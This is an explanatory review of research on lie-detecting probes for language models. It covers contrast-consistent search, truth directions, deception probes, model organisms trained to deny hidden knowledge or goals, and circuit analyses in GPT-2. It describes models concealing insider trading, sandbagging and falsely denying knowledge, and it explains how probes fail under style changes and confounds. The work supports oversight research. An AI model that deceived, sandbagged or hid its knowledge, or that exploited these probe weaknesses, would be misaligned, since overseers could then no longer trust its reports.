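Comparing an honest answer with a lie in response to the same question would rule out this rival explanation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers first found multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint towards a different letter and sampled up to 16 more answers, looking for questions that produced both an honest and a deceptive answer. This gave them 197 to 601 questions per model. But the two answers to each question differ in their words. With denials of knowledge, nobody can hold both the question and the words fixed without changing what the model knows, because whether a denial is a lie depends on what the model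 knows.

Models trained to keep a secret provide another test. Liars' Bench includes a version of Llama that knows the user's gender and denies it. On its answers, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, slightly above the random limit of 0.824. When the researchers ran the same transcripts through the original Llama as a control, the score fell to 0.629. On a Mistral model trained to keep the same secret, the direction scored only 0.440.

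This control also showed that some tests were uninformative. Other versions of Llama give false answers when a trigger appears in the prompt. The knowledge direction scored 0.943 on one of them, but it scored 0.937 when the original Llama processed the same transcripts. The lies were detectable from the text, so the high score was not evidence that the direction detected anything special about the lying model.

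### How many lies the detectors caught

These AUROC figures measure how well the detectors rank answers, but the invented team wants to believe the model whenever the probe doesn't flag an answer. Al Zami and colleagues also set strict thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At those thresholds, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies on any model, averaged over its datasets. The widened persona direction did best, catching 47% on Llama, while the knowledge direction caught 21%. On Qwen, no detector caught more than 3%.

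An explanation can therefore pass a test and still not justify the intended use. For example, a lie detector may respond to what the model knows, but too weakly to catch most lies when false alarms must be rare.

### Guarding against lucky choices

The researchers designed their ten new characters after seeing the persona direction fail on false denials, so they acknowledge that this set was development data, not a blind test. To test whether their choice of characters mattered, they drew 35 characters at random from an existing collection of 274. They repeatedly split these into groups as if some were deceptive and others honest, and built directions from them in the usual way.

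Before scoring any directions, they chose six comparisons and set what would count as passing each. The widened direction passed four. For example, it averaged 0.899 over Llama's five benchmark datasets, while only 2.5% of the random-character directions exceeded 0.814. It also did better on lies from a separate collection.

It failed both comparisons that most directly concerned the new characters. On the full false-denial set it scored 0.912, but the top 2.5% of random-character directions scored above 0.938. Adding the ten characters raised the average over the five datasets by 0.101, but adding random characters sometimes raised it by more than 0.253. The researchers chose the new characters to fix a particular failure, but the results do not show that this choice caused the improvement.

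Fixing criteria in advance prevents researchers from choosing a favourable comparison afterwards, but it does not ensure that a detector will work elsewhere. The second version of the knowledge direction, built from the better-matched questions, met all 11 criteria the researchers had set before evaluating it. They also fixed their protocol in advance for an outside lie-detection competition, but there a detector that combined the widened persona direction with a knowledge direction would have placed 16th of 30, while an ordinary trained probe would have placed 5th.

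### Text-only baselines and random networks

The word search that scored 0.916 is an example of a text-only baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers report such a baseline, called the floor, with every probe score. They can then calculate how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. Garg usually sets it to 1 for published language-model probes. On the false-denial set, the layer-40 probe scores 0.936, so the formula gives (0.936 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916), or about 0.24. The widened persona direction scores 0.912, slightly below the floor of 0.916.

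Garg calculated floors for several well-known results. Some probes predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversations got 92% to 98%, so the probes' scores do not show that the model represents anything about the user beyond what the words reveal. The truth directions of Marks and Tegmark exceeded their floor by much more. Their probes, trained on statements about which number is larger, classified statements about Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a text classifier trained on the same statements scored at chance on the translations.

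A related control replaces the trained network with a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

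To check for similar artefacts in AI research, Méloux and colleagues take a network with the same architecture but random weights and fit a probe to it in the usual way. They repeat this with B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, which occurs when none of them matches the trained network. If one does, the p-value rises to 9.5%, above the usual 5% threshold.

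They tried this on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. They also tested probes for the locations of named places in another small model. For the random baseline, they kept that model's input embeddings (the numbers that stand for each token) and randomised the later computations. These probes passed in the final layers.

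A probe can work even on an untrained network, because random weights still turn different words into different activations, and the probe can learn which activations come with words like "awful". But training can make a large difference. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on three recent models and between 0.60 and 0.68 on versions of them with random weights.

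The invented team could fit its lie probe to a copy of its model with random weights. If that probe also caught nearly all of the 300 lies, their wording alone would probably explain the original probe's record. If it did not, the team would have ruled out only the idea that a probe on any network would work as well. A trained network might have learned to represent confident phrasing, and a probe that detected this phrasing instead of lying would easily pass the test. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network a very low bar.

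### What changing the activations can show

Researchers can also test how changing the activations affects the model's behaviour. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. If this makes the model lie more, the direction affects what the model does and is not merely a by-product.

Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama in 27 role-play scenarios that gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the widened persona direction lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, while two random directions had no clear effect. But the original persona direction worked just as well, and the steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters. The direction may therefore have reduced disclosure by changing the model's style of speaking. As with the neuron that affected the Spanish article,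 the effect does not establish what the direction represents.

A probe can be right even if steering fails. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that detected a concept best were generally not those that changed the model's behaviour most, and directions closer to the difference of means steered better. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

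In another common experiment, researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations. If the model then does worse at a task, they often conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it did not. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information may still be in the activations. For example, a network might store the same yes-or-no value in two places, while the probe uses only one of them. Deleting the probe's direction removes that copy. Whether performance drops depends on which copy the later layers use, but the network still has the value.

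Jiang tested this on small networks by fitting a new probe after each deletion. The new probes recovered the original accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it. A better test is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when random directions were deleted. Information that a linear probe cannot detect might still survive.

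*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes one direction that predicted the label better than chance, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. By Jiang's argument, the model may still have used the information, which could also have been present along other directions.

An intervention can also create activations that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers also built networks in which such unnatural activations switched on normally dormant pathways and produced just the behaviour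 their hypothesis predicted. Other unnatural activations are harmless, for example when later layers ignore the change.

The invented team could use interventions to support particular parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the model uses the state the probe detects. Interventions would not show that this state also occurs when the model falsely denies knowing how to purify a toxin. The closest evidence for that is still a set of denials that the team can confirm are true or false. The table lists the tests the team could combine.

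| Test | Rival it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The words alone account for the score | What the probe uses beyond the words |
| Lies and honest answers with identical wording | The probe responds to the wording of the reply | The questions may differ in topic or difficulty |
| Lies and honest answers to the same question | The probe responds to the question | The answers differ in wording |
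| Random directions on the same cases | Almost any direction would do as well | Which difference between the groups the probe detects |
| Directions from random characters | Any role-play would produce as good a direction | Whether the direction reflects deception or style |
| Original model on a fine-tuned model's transcripts | The text gives the lies away | Whether the probe detects lying or another effect of the fine-tuning |
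| Randomly initialised networks | The score does not depend on training | Which learned property the probe detects |
| Steering | The direction has no effect on behaviour | What the direction represents, and whether the effect occurs naturally |
| Deleting directions until no linear probe works | The model does not use the information | Information stored in a nonlinear form, and damage to other functions |
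| Criteria fixed in advance | The researchers chose a favourable comparison afterwards | Whether the result holds for other models and kinds of lie |

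## Lie-detecting probes whose explanations proved wrong

The safety team hopes to show that its probe works because the model represents its own lies as untrue. Since 2022, researchers have explained several other probes in much the same way, and later tests contradicted the explanations. We can identify which step in each explanation was wrong.

### Truth without labels (2022–2023)

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. The researchers add "Yes" to each question and record the activations, then do the same with "No". They subtract each group's average so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then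 gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. A computer adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Assigning 0.5 to everything would also make the first term zero, so the second term rules this out by adding 0.25 per question to the loss.

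Burns and colleagues argued that the method should find truth because truth is consistent under negation, and few other features in a language model are likely to be. If so, the probe should work on unfamiliar tasks and even when the model's own answers are wrong. Early results were consistent with this. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, versus 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers began the prompts with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not. They did not test the method on lies because they knew of no suitable test.

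A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the same condition. For example, a probe that detects mentions of animals would give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions one, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so L is zero, its lowest possible value.

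The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that fitting would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), while many could tell "Banana" from "Shed" every time. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion. In another, Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting points.

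The explanation failed at the claim that the probe measures truth and not something else. Truth is consistent, but other features can be too. The original results had already suggested that the consistency condition contributed little to the probe's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tested the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations varied most. This method doesn't use the consistency condition, and it was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than the probe.

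Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have similar problems, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are consistent under negation too. They also acknowledge another possible explanation of the Alice result, which is that the probe detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

### Truth directions and the word "not" (2023–2024)

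Training a probe on labelled statements removes some of this ambiguity. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one on statements labelled as true or false. If the probe worked because the model represents truth, it should also work on statements negated with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this probe and contrast-consistent search in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, reports that they used LLaMA 30B and that both methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways". Natarajan and colleagues note that the labelled probe misclassified even negated versions of statements from its own training data.

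A few months later, Marks and Tegmark suggested a reason. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations of true and false statements about cities separated clearly, as did those of the negated statements, but along almost perpendicular directions. The model may represent both truth and close association, such as that between Beijing and China. The association goes with truth in plain statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China".

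Some simple algebra shows why this would produce perpendicular directions. Let T be the average change in the activations due to truth, and A the change due to association. True and false statements then differ by T + A if they are affirmative and by T − A if they are negated. The dot product of the two, which is zero for perpendicular directions, is

(T + A) · (T − A) = |T|² − |A|².

If the model represents truth and association equally strongly, the directions that separate true from false in affirmative and negated statements are perpendicular, and a probe fitted to affirmative statements is useless on negated ones. If association is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If truth is stronger, the probe also works on negated statements. Researchers cannot tell which case applies by labeling more affirmative statements, because truth and association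 always match in those statements.

In the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements about numbers was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70B model the two shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models have a more general representation of truth. They also ruled out the rival explanation that their probes detect probable text, because the most probable ending of a negated statement is usually false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

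In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a repair that uses two directions, one for truth and one for whether the statement is affirmative or negated, so that the probe does not confuse them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested a probe of this design on lies a Mistral model actually told, using four datasets and two layers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.14 to 0.80 and averaged about 0.48, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. The lowest scores, 0.14 and 0.15, were on false denials of hazardous knowledge, the kind of lie that worries the invented team.

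The repair dealt with a confusion that researchers had already identified, and there is no reason to expect it to remove others. It also concerns whether a statement is true, but the team needs to know whether the model is lying. A direction that works for factual statements may not be the one the model uses to represent false claims about itself.

### Probes for the intention to deceive (2025)

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive, where earlier work had targeted false statements. They introduced the instruction-pair probe, which Natarajan and colleagues later fitted using honest and deceptive instructions. The natural explanation was that the probe detects an intention to deceive. If so, it should raise an alarm whenever the model means to mislead someone, but not when it writes a story.

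The first half of the prediction did well. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. But the second half failed, because the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers. In a follow-up study, Avi Parrack and two colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Levy's *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* had already found in 2024 that a related detector caught most lies but also responded to much else. It seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

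The training instructions may have caused this. A model has to play a character quite unlike its usual one when it pretends to be a deceptive person, but hardly has to change when it pretends to be an honest one. If so, intending to deceive and playing a character went together throughout the training data, and the probe could have learned to detect either. The link between the intended property and what the probe measures failed here too.

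Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the published code also set the threshold incorrectly. The original researchers had meant to set it so that 1% of harmless responses would raise an alarm, with each response scored by the average over its tokens. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and took the 99th percentile of their scores. Suppose that 98 of 100 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 4, so the 99th percentile is 0. A threshold just above 0 would flag both short responses, which is 2% of the total. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses on a role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

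Natarajan and colleagues (February 2026) still hold that these probes detect intent, but they doubt that one probe can detect every kind. They fitted 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, training facts, layers and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the training facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes respond to intent and not to the content of the statements. But the result counts against the simple version of the explanation, because if all the instructions produced the same intention and the probes detected it, the choice of instruction should not matter so much.

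Their remedy is to match the probe to the kind of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffs, concealment and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate data, reached 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The last figure is inflated because they picked each probe after seeing how all of them had done on that dataset. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that choosing a probe in advance can also work when the user knows what kind of deception to expect. Even so, a probe fitted to lies told under pressure raised the score on one part of MASK only from 0.374 to 0.697.

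For the invented team, this would mean fitting a new probe to concealment instead of relying on the one with the perfect record. In the study, instructions about concealment did particularly well on deliberate underperformance, but the best AUROC there was only 0.657.

### Changes of style (May 2026)

In May 2026, Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* examined why probes with nearly perfect scores fail on new material. Kumar fitted probes to answers that four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 gave when instructed to be honest or to lie, then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a small child's. A change of style should not affect a probe that detects deception. But the average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and to 0.485, worse than guessing, on the 27B model, the largest.

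Kumar wrote down four explanations and their predictions beforehand. One was that the probes really detect the model's uncertainty about its next word. Removing the effect of this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, which is good evidence against that explanation. Another was that all deception lies along a single direction. Kumar rejects this partly because the direction of greatest variation gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That is a weak argument, since every linear probe measures along a single direction, including those that scored above 0.99. Better evidence is that probes fitted to one kind of deception did not work on others. On the 27B model, a probe fitted to instructed lies about facts scored 0.147 on MASK.

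Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data.

Comparing the new 27B probe's 0.983 with the original 0.485 exaggerates the effect of the varied styles, because the new probe used layer 34 and the old one used layer 27. A probe fitted at layer 34 without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the four unfamiliar styles. Adding varied training data raised this to 0.983, which is useful but a small part of the total improvement. The varied data may also have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose layer 34 during that experiment.

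A more serious doubt is whether the repaired probe detects lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and given the correct answer. On the two models Kumar checked, the original probes scored these examples as deceptive as reliably as real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The probes apparently responded to the instruction to lie, whether or not the model then lied. Kumar acknowledges that the style-trained probes may have learned to recognise the same instruction more robustly. Such a probe could help detect that someone has told a model to deceive people, but the invented team is worried about a model that hides its knowledge without being told to.

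The recovery shows that varied data can make a probe work on styles it wasn't trained on, even when nobody knows what the probe detects. But researchers still need possible explanations to decide what to vary, and here someone first had to suspect that style was the problem. Adding pirate and robot styles to the data could not show whether the probe detected lying or being told to lie, because the same instructions produced the lies in every style. To find out, a researcher would have to think of that alternative explanation and collect lies that the model told for other reasons.

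Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give direct evidence that interpretation can help when the training data stay the same. They fitted a probe to role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception by a small Llama model. They also broke the training activations into 100 components. For each component, a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. They then fitted a new probe using only the 19 components with the top rating.

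On reports that concealed insider trading, interpretation raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. Choosing components with the help of labelled test data gave at most 0.929, so interpretation closed 78% of the gap. On deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%, from 0.606 to 0.662 out of a possible 0.832. Keeping the 19 components with the most variation did worse on both. The study covers one model and one training set, and nobody checked by intervention whether the descriptions were accurate. Still, the descriptions contained some information about which components would work elsewhere, whereas the probe's own weights did not, since the components it relied on most failed to carry over.

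### Liars that may not have been lying (June 2026)

To get a model to lie without telling it to in the prompt, researchers often train it to lie. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, question whether such models are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex.

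They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. For three of the families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. The best evidence came from models trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. But one of these models, which had supposedly learned that the user was female, assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases where gender mattered.

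This makes earlier tests hard to interpret, although it does not prove that the models had no hidden beliefs. When a detector flagged nothing, there may have been no lie to detect, and when it flagged a statement, it may have picked up some other effect of the training. Here the doubt is about the explanation's first step, that the model represents its own statement as false.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new model organisms from two versions of Qwen, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One of them states in its reasoning that the user is a woman, then tells her that it has no information about her gender. They removed training examples whose reasoning did not clearly express the belief. Because they had trained the reasoning too, they also tested for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends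 on the speaker's gender. The gender models used the intended gender in 60% of these tasks when built from the older Qwen and 78% when built from the newer one.

They then tried four detectors. The first was the instruction-pair probe. The second applied a probe to the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third classified the model by how likely it was to say yes to each of 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was another language model, which judged the answer after reading the reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

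| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. This selection is hard to avoid, because any method of establishing what a model believes has to expose the lie in some setting. Models that never reveal their beliefs are therefore excluded, so the detectors are never tested on the best liars.

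The probes failed for different reasons. The instruction-pair probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers, but its threshold was set wrong. To see whether training had caused the problem, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance on this version either, so they could not detect this kind of lie. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85, which suggests training had changed something it relied on.

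One could also ask the model whether its statements are true. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained to lie could classify their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82, and that their best technique raised this only to 0.88. But the reliability of a model's own account depends on the model. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B 22 questions about hidden goals and training, it falsely confessed on four, once to having a hidden objective.

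### Better results from richer data (October 2026)

In October 2026, *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much stronger detection, including of the kind of hidden-goal denial that Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed to detect. The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 types and fitted several kinds of probe. The most flexible was a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

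In the most relevant test, two models deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. The flexible probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Because the test uses two models, the question and the denial can both be kept the same, so their wording can't explain the result.

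The result is good news for the invented team, which could train one copy of its model on some harmless secret facts, leave another copy ignorant of them, and have both deny knowing them. But because the copies would differ in their training, a probe might be detecting the model's familiarity with a subject rather than its lying. This might not matter much for denials of knowledge, because a model that is familiar with the answer and says it doesn't know is usually lying. It would matter a great deal for a claim such as "I have never helped anyone purify this toxin", which a model familiar with the toxin could make truthfully.

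A more flexible probe is probably not enough by itself. Moustafa and colleagues also tried one that could use interactions between activations, and it averaged 0.42 on their four datasets, below the 0.47 of logistic regression, though they had far less training data than the larger dataset provides. The researchers who built the larger dataset also designed it to break particular correlations. In many of its conversations, the model answers a question and then has to say whether the answer was honest. The dataset contains all four combinations of honest and dishonest answers and follow-ups, so a probe cannot identify a lie in the follow-up just by detecting that the first answer was false. In testing, the researchers also compared a probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" answers to the same follow-up question, which cancels out whatever the conversation itself contributes.

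These choices depend on ideas about what else a probe might detect, so in that sense the strongest results so far combine broad data with explanation. But nobody has shown what the flexible probe responds to. The dataset is also largely artificial, and only 5.5% of its conversations contain written reasoning.

### What the failed explanations had in common

The explanations all came from how researchers had designed the method or the data. Burns and colleagues looked for a consistent direction because truth is consistent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the model honest and deceptive instructions, so the difference in its activations was supposed to represent an intention to deceive. Developers trained models to make false statements and labelled those statements as lies. These design choices are good reasons to hope that a probe will find the intended property, but they are not evidence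 about what the network computes.

In every case, something else could have varied along with that property: association in the affirmative statements, a character in the role-play instructions, and the instruction itself in Kumar's experiments. A newer proposal has the same weakness. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) argues that lying leaves signs of internal conflict, and reports that a probe fitted to lies about geography scored a perfect 1.0 on science and history. But all the lies came from one role-play template, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

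The cases that exposed the problem were often easy to make. Researchers added "not" to a sentence, put "Banana" at the end of a prompt, or asked for an answer in the voice of a pirate. These tests didn't require a dangerous model or information that only the model had. The team could run similar checks on its own probe in a few days, before trying to collect any denials.

Even a correct explanation may cover less than the user needs. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Asked about the toxin, a model might answer that purification is difficult and that published accounts disagree. If both claims are true, a probe that detects the model's representation of untruth has nothing to detect, yet the tester may well conclude that the model does not know the answer.

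Fumerton objected that we should trust an explanation only if explanations of its kind have usually turned out to be right. We can't estimate that success rate from these cases, because failed explanations attract more attention. But the cases do give us a reason not to assign the belief-tracking explanation a high starting probability merely because the team built its training data to isolate lying. Earlier teams had taken similar care with their probes.

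## Explanations of circuits and features that were revised

To trust its probe on denials because of how the probe works, the safety team would want an account of which parts of the network produce the state the probe detects, and when. Researchers have published accounts this detailed for a few simple tasks, and other researchers have since tested them.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known explanation concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

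GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to a later one. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task, meaning the part of the network that does most of the work. In outline, the circuit has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention paid to "John".
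3. The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by replacing activations. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that head mattered. They measured the preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 (e^3.56) times as probable as the wrong one. They started with the heads that affected the output directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and worked backwards.

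To check the result, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. Other checks revealed gaps. When they disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the two results differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model was using something that the circuit left out.

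The account did predict where the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the middle of each passage, saying, for example, that Mary had a good day. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

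The safety team similarly wants to use its own explanation to predict what will happen in a new kind of case. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also found that some heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original sentences did not cover.

### When changing one direction misleads

The team's explanation is finer-grained than an account of whole heads, since it says that the model represents untruth along a particular direction. Researchers can test such a claim by replacing the activations along that direction only. If a is the activation for the current input, a′ the activation for another input, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

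a + (v · a′ − v · a) v.

Even if the model then behaves, in the relevant respect, as though it had received the other input, it may not store the information along v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

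Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ also contains x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is always 0, although it would affect the output if it weren't. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that does not involve h₃. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, but only because it uses the information in h₁ to switch on h₂, a route the network never uses on its own.

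Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They ran an automated search for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. In the feed-forward part of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for this task, patching the best direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. After they deleted the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%. Replacing the whole feed-forward activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The search still found an effective direction after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

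They also found a direction that passed these checks. It lies in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along this direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. After a similar deletion, patching still removed 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the deletion test also rejects good explanations. They applied it to h₃ in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Deleting the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output lowers the patch's result from 5 to 1.8 and leaves a direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling that direction to length 1 restores the result to 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction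 gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the right direction's 1.8. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden units makes the directions swap roles. They argue that this would not work in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the odds this much is significant. But both groups found the name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the feed-forward part of that layer represents it. They disagree mainly about whether the deletion test is sound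 and whether "illusion" is the right word.

If the model began to lie when the team patched it along the probe's direction, the team would still need to check that the patch had not activated a route the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu cite this episode as a reason to state such assumptions when first publishing a circuit.

### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

GPT-2 small sometimes chooses the wrong name. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits for the task reproduce these errors. They used the original circuit and three found by automated methods, and replaced everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuits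 chose the correct name, since there were only two to choose from.

An overall average would hide this because the model got only 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. The original circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its errors, or about 98.8% of all its answers. But predicting that the model always picks the right name would match 99.1%, without describing anything inside the network.

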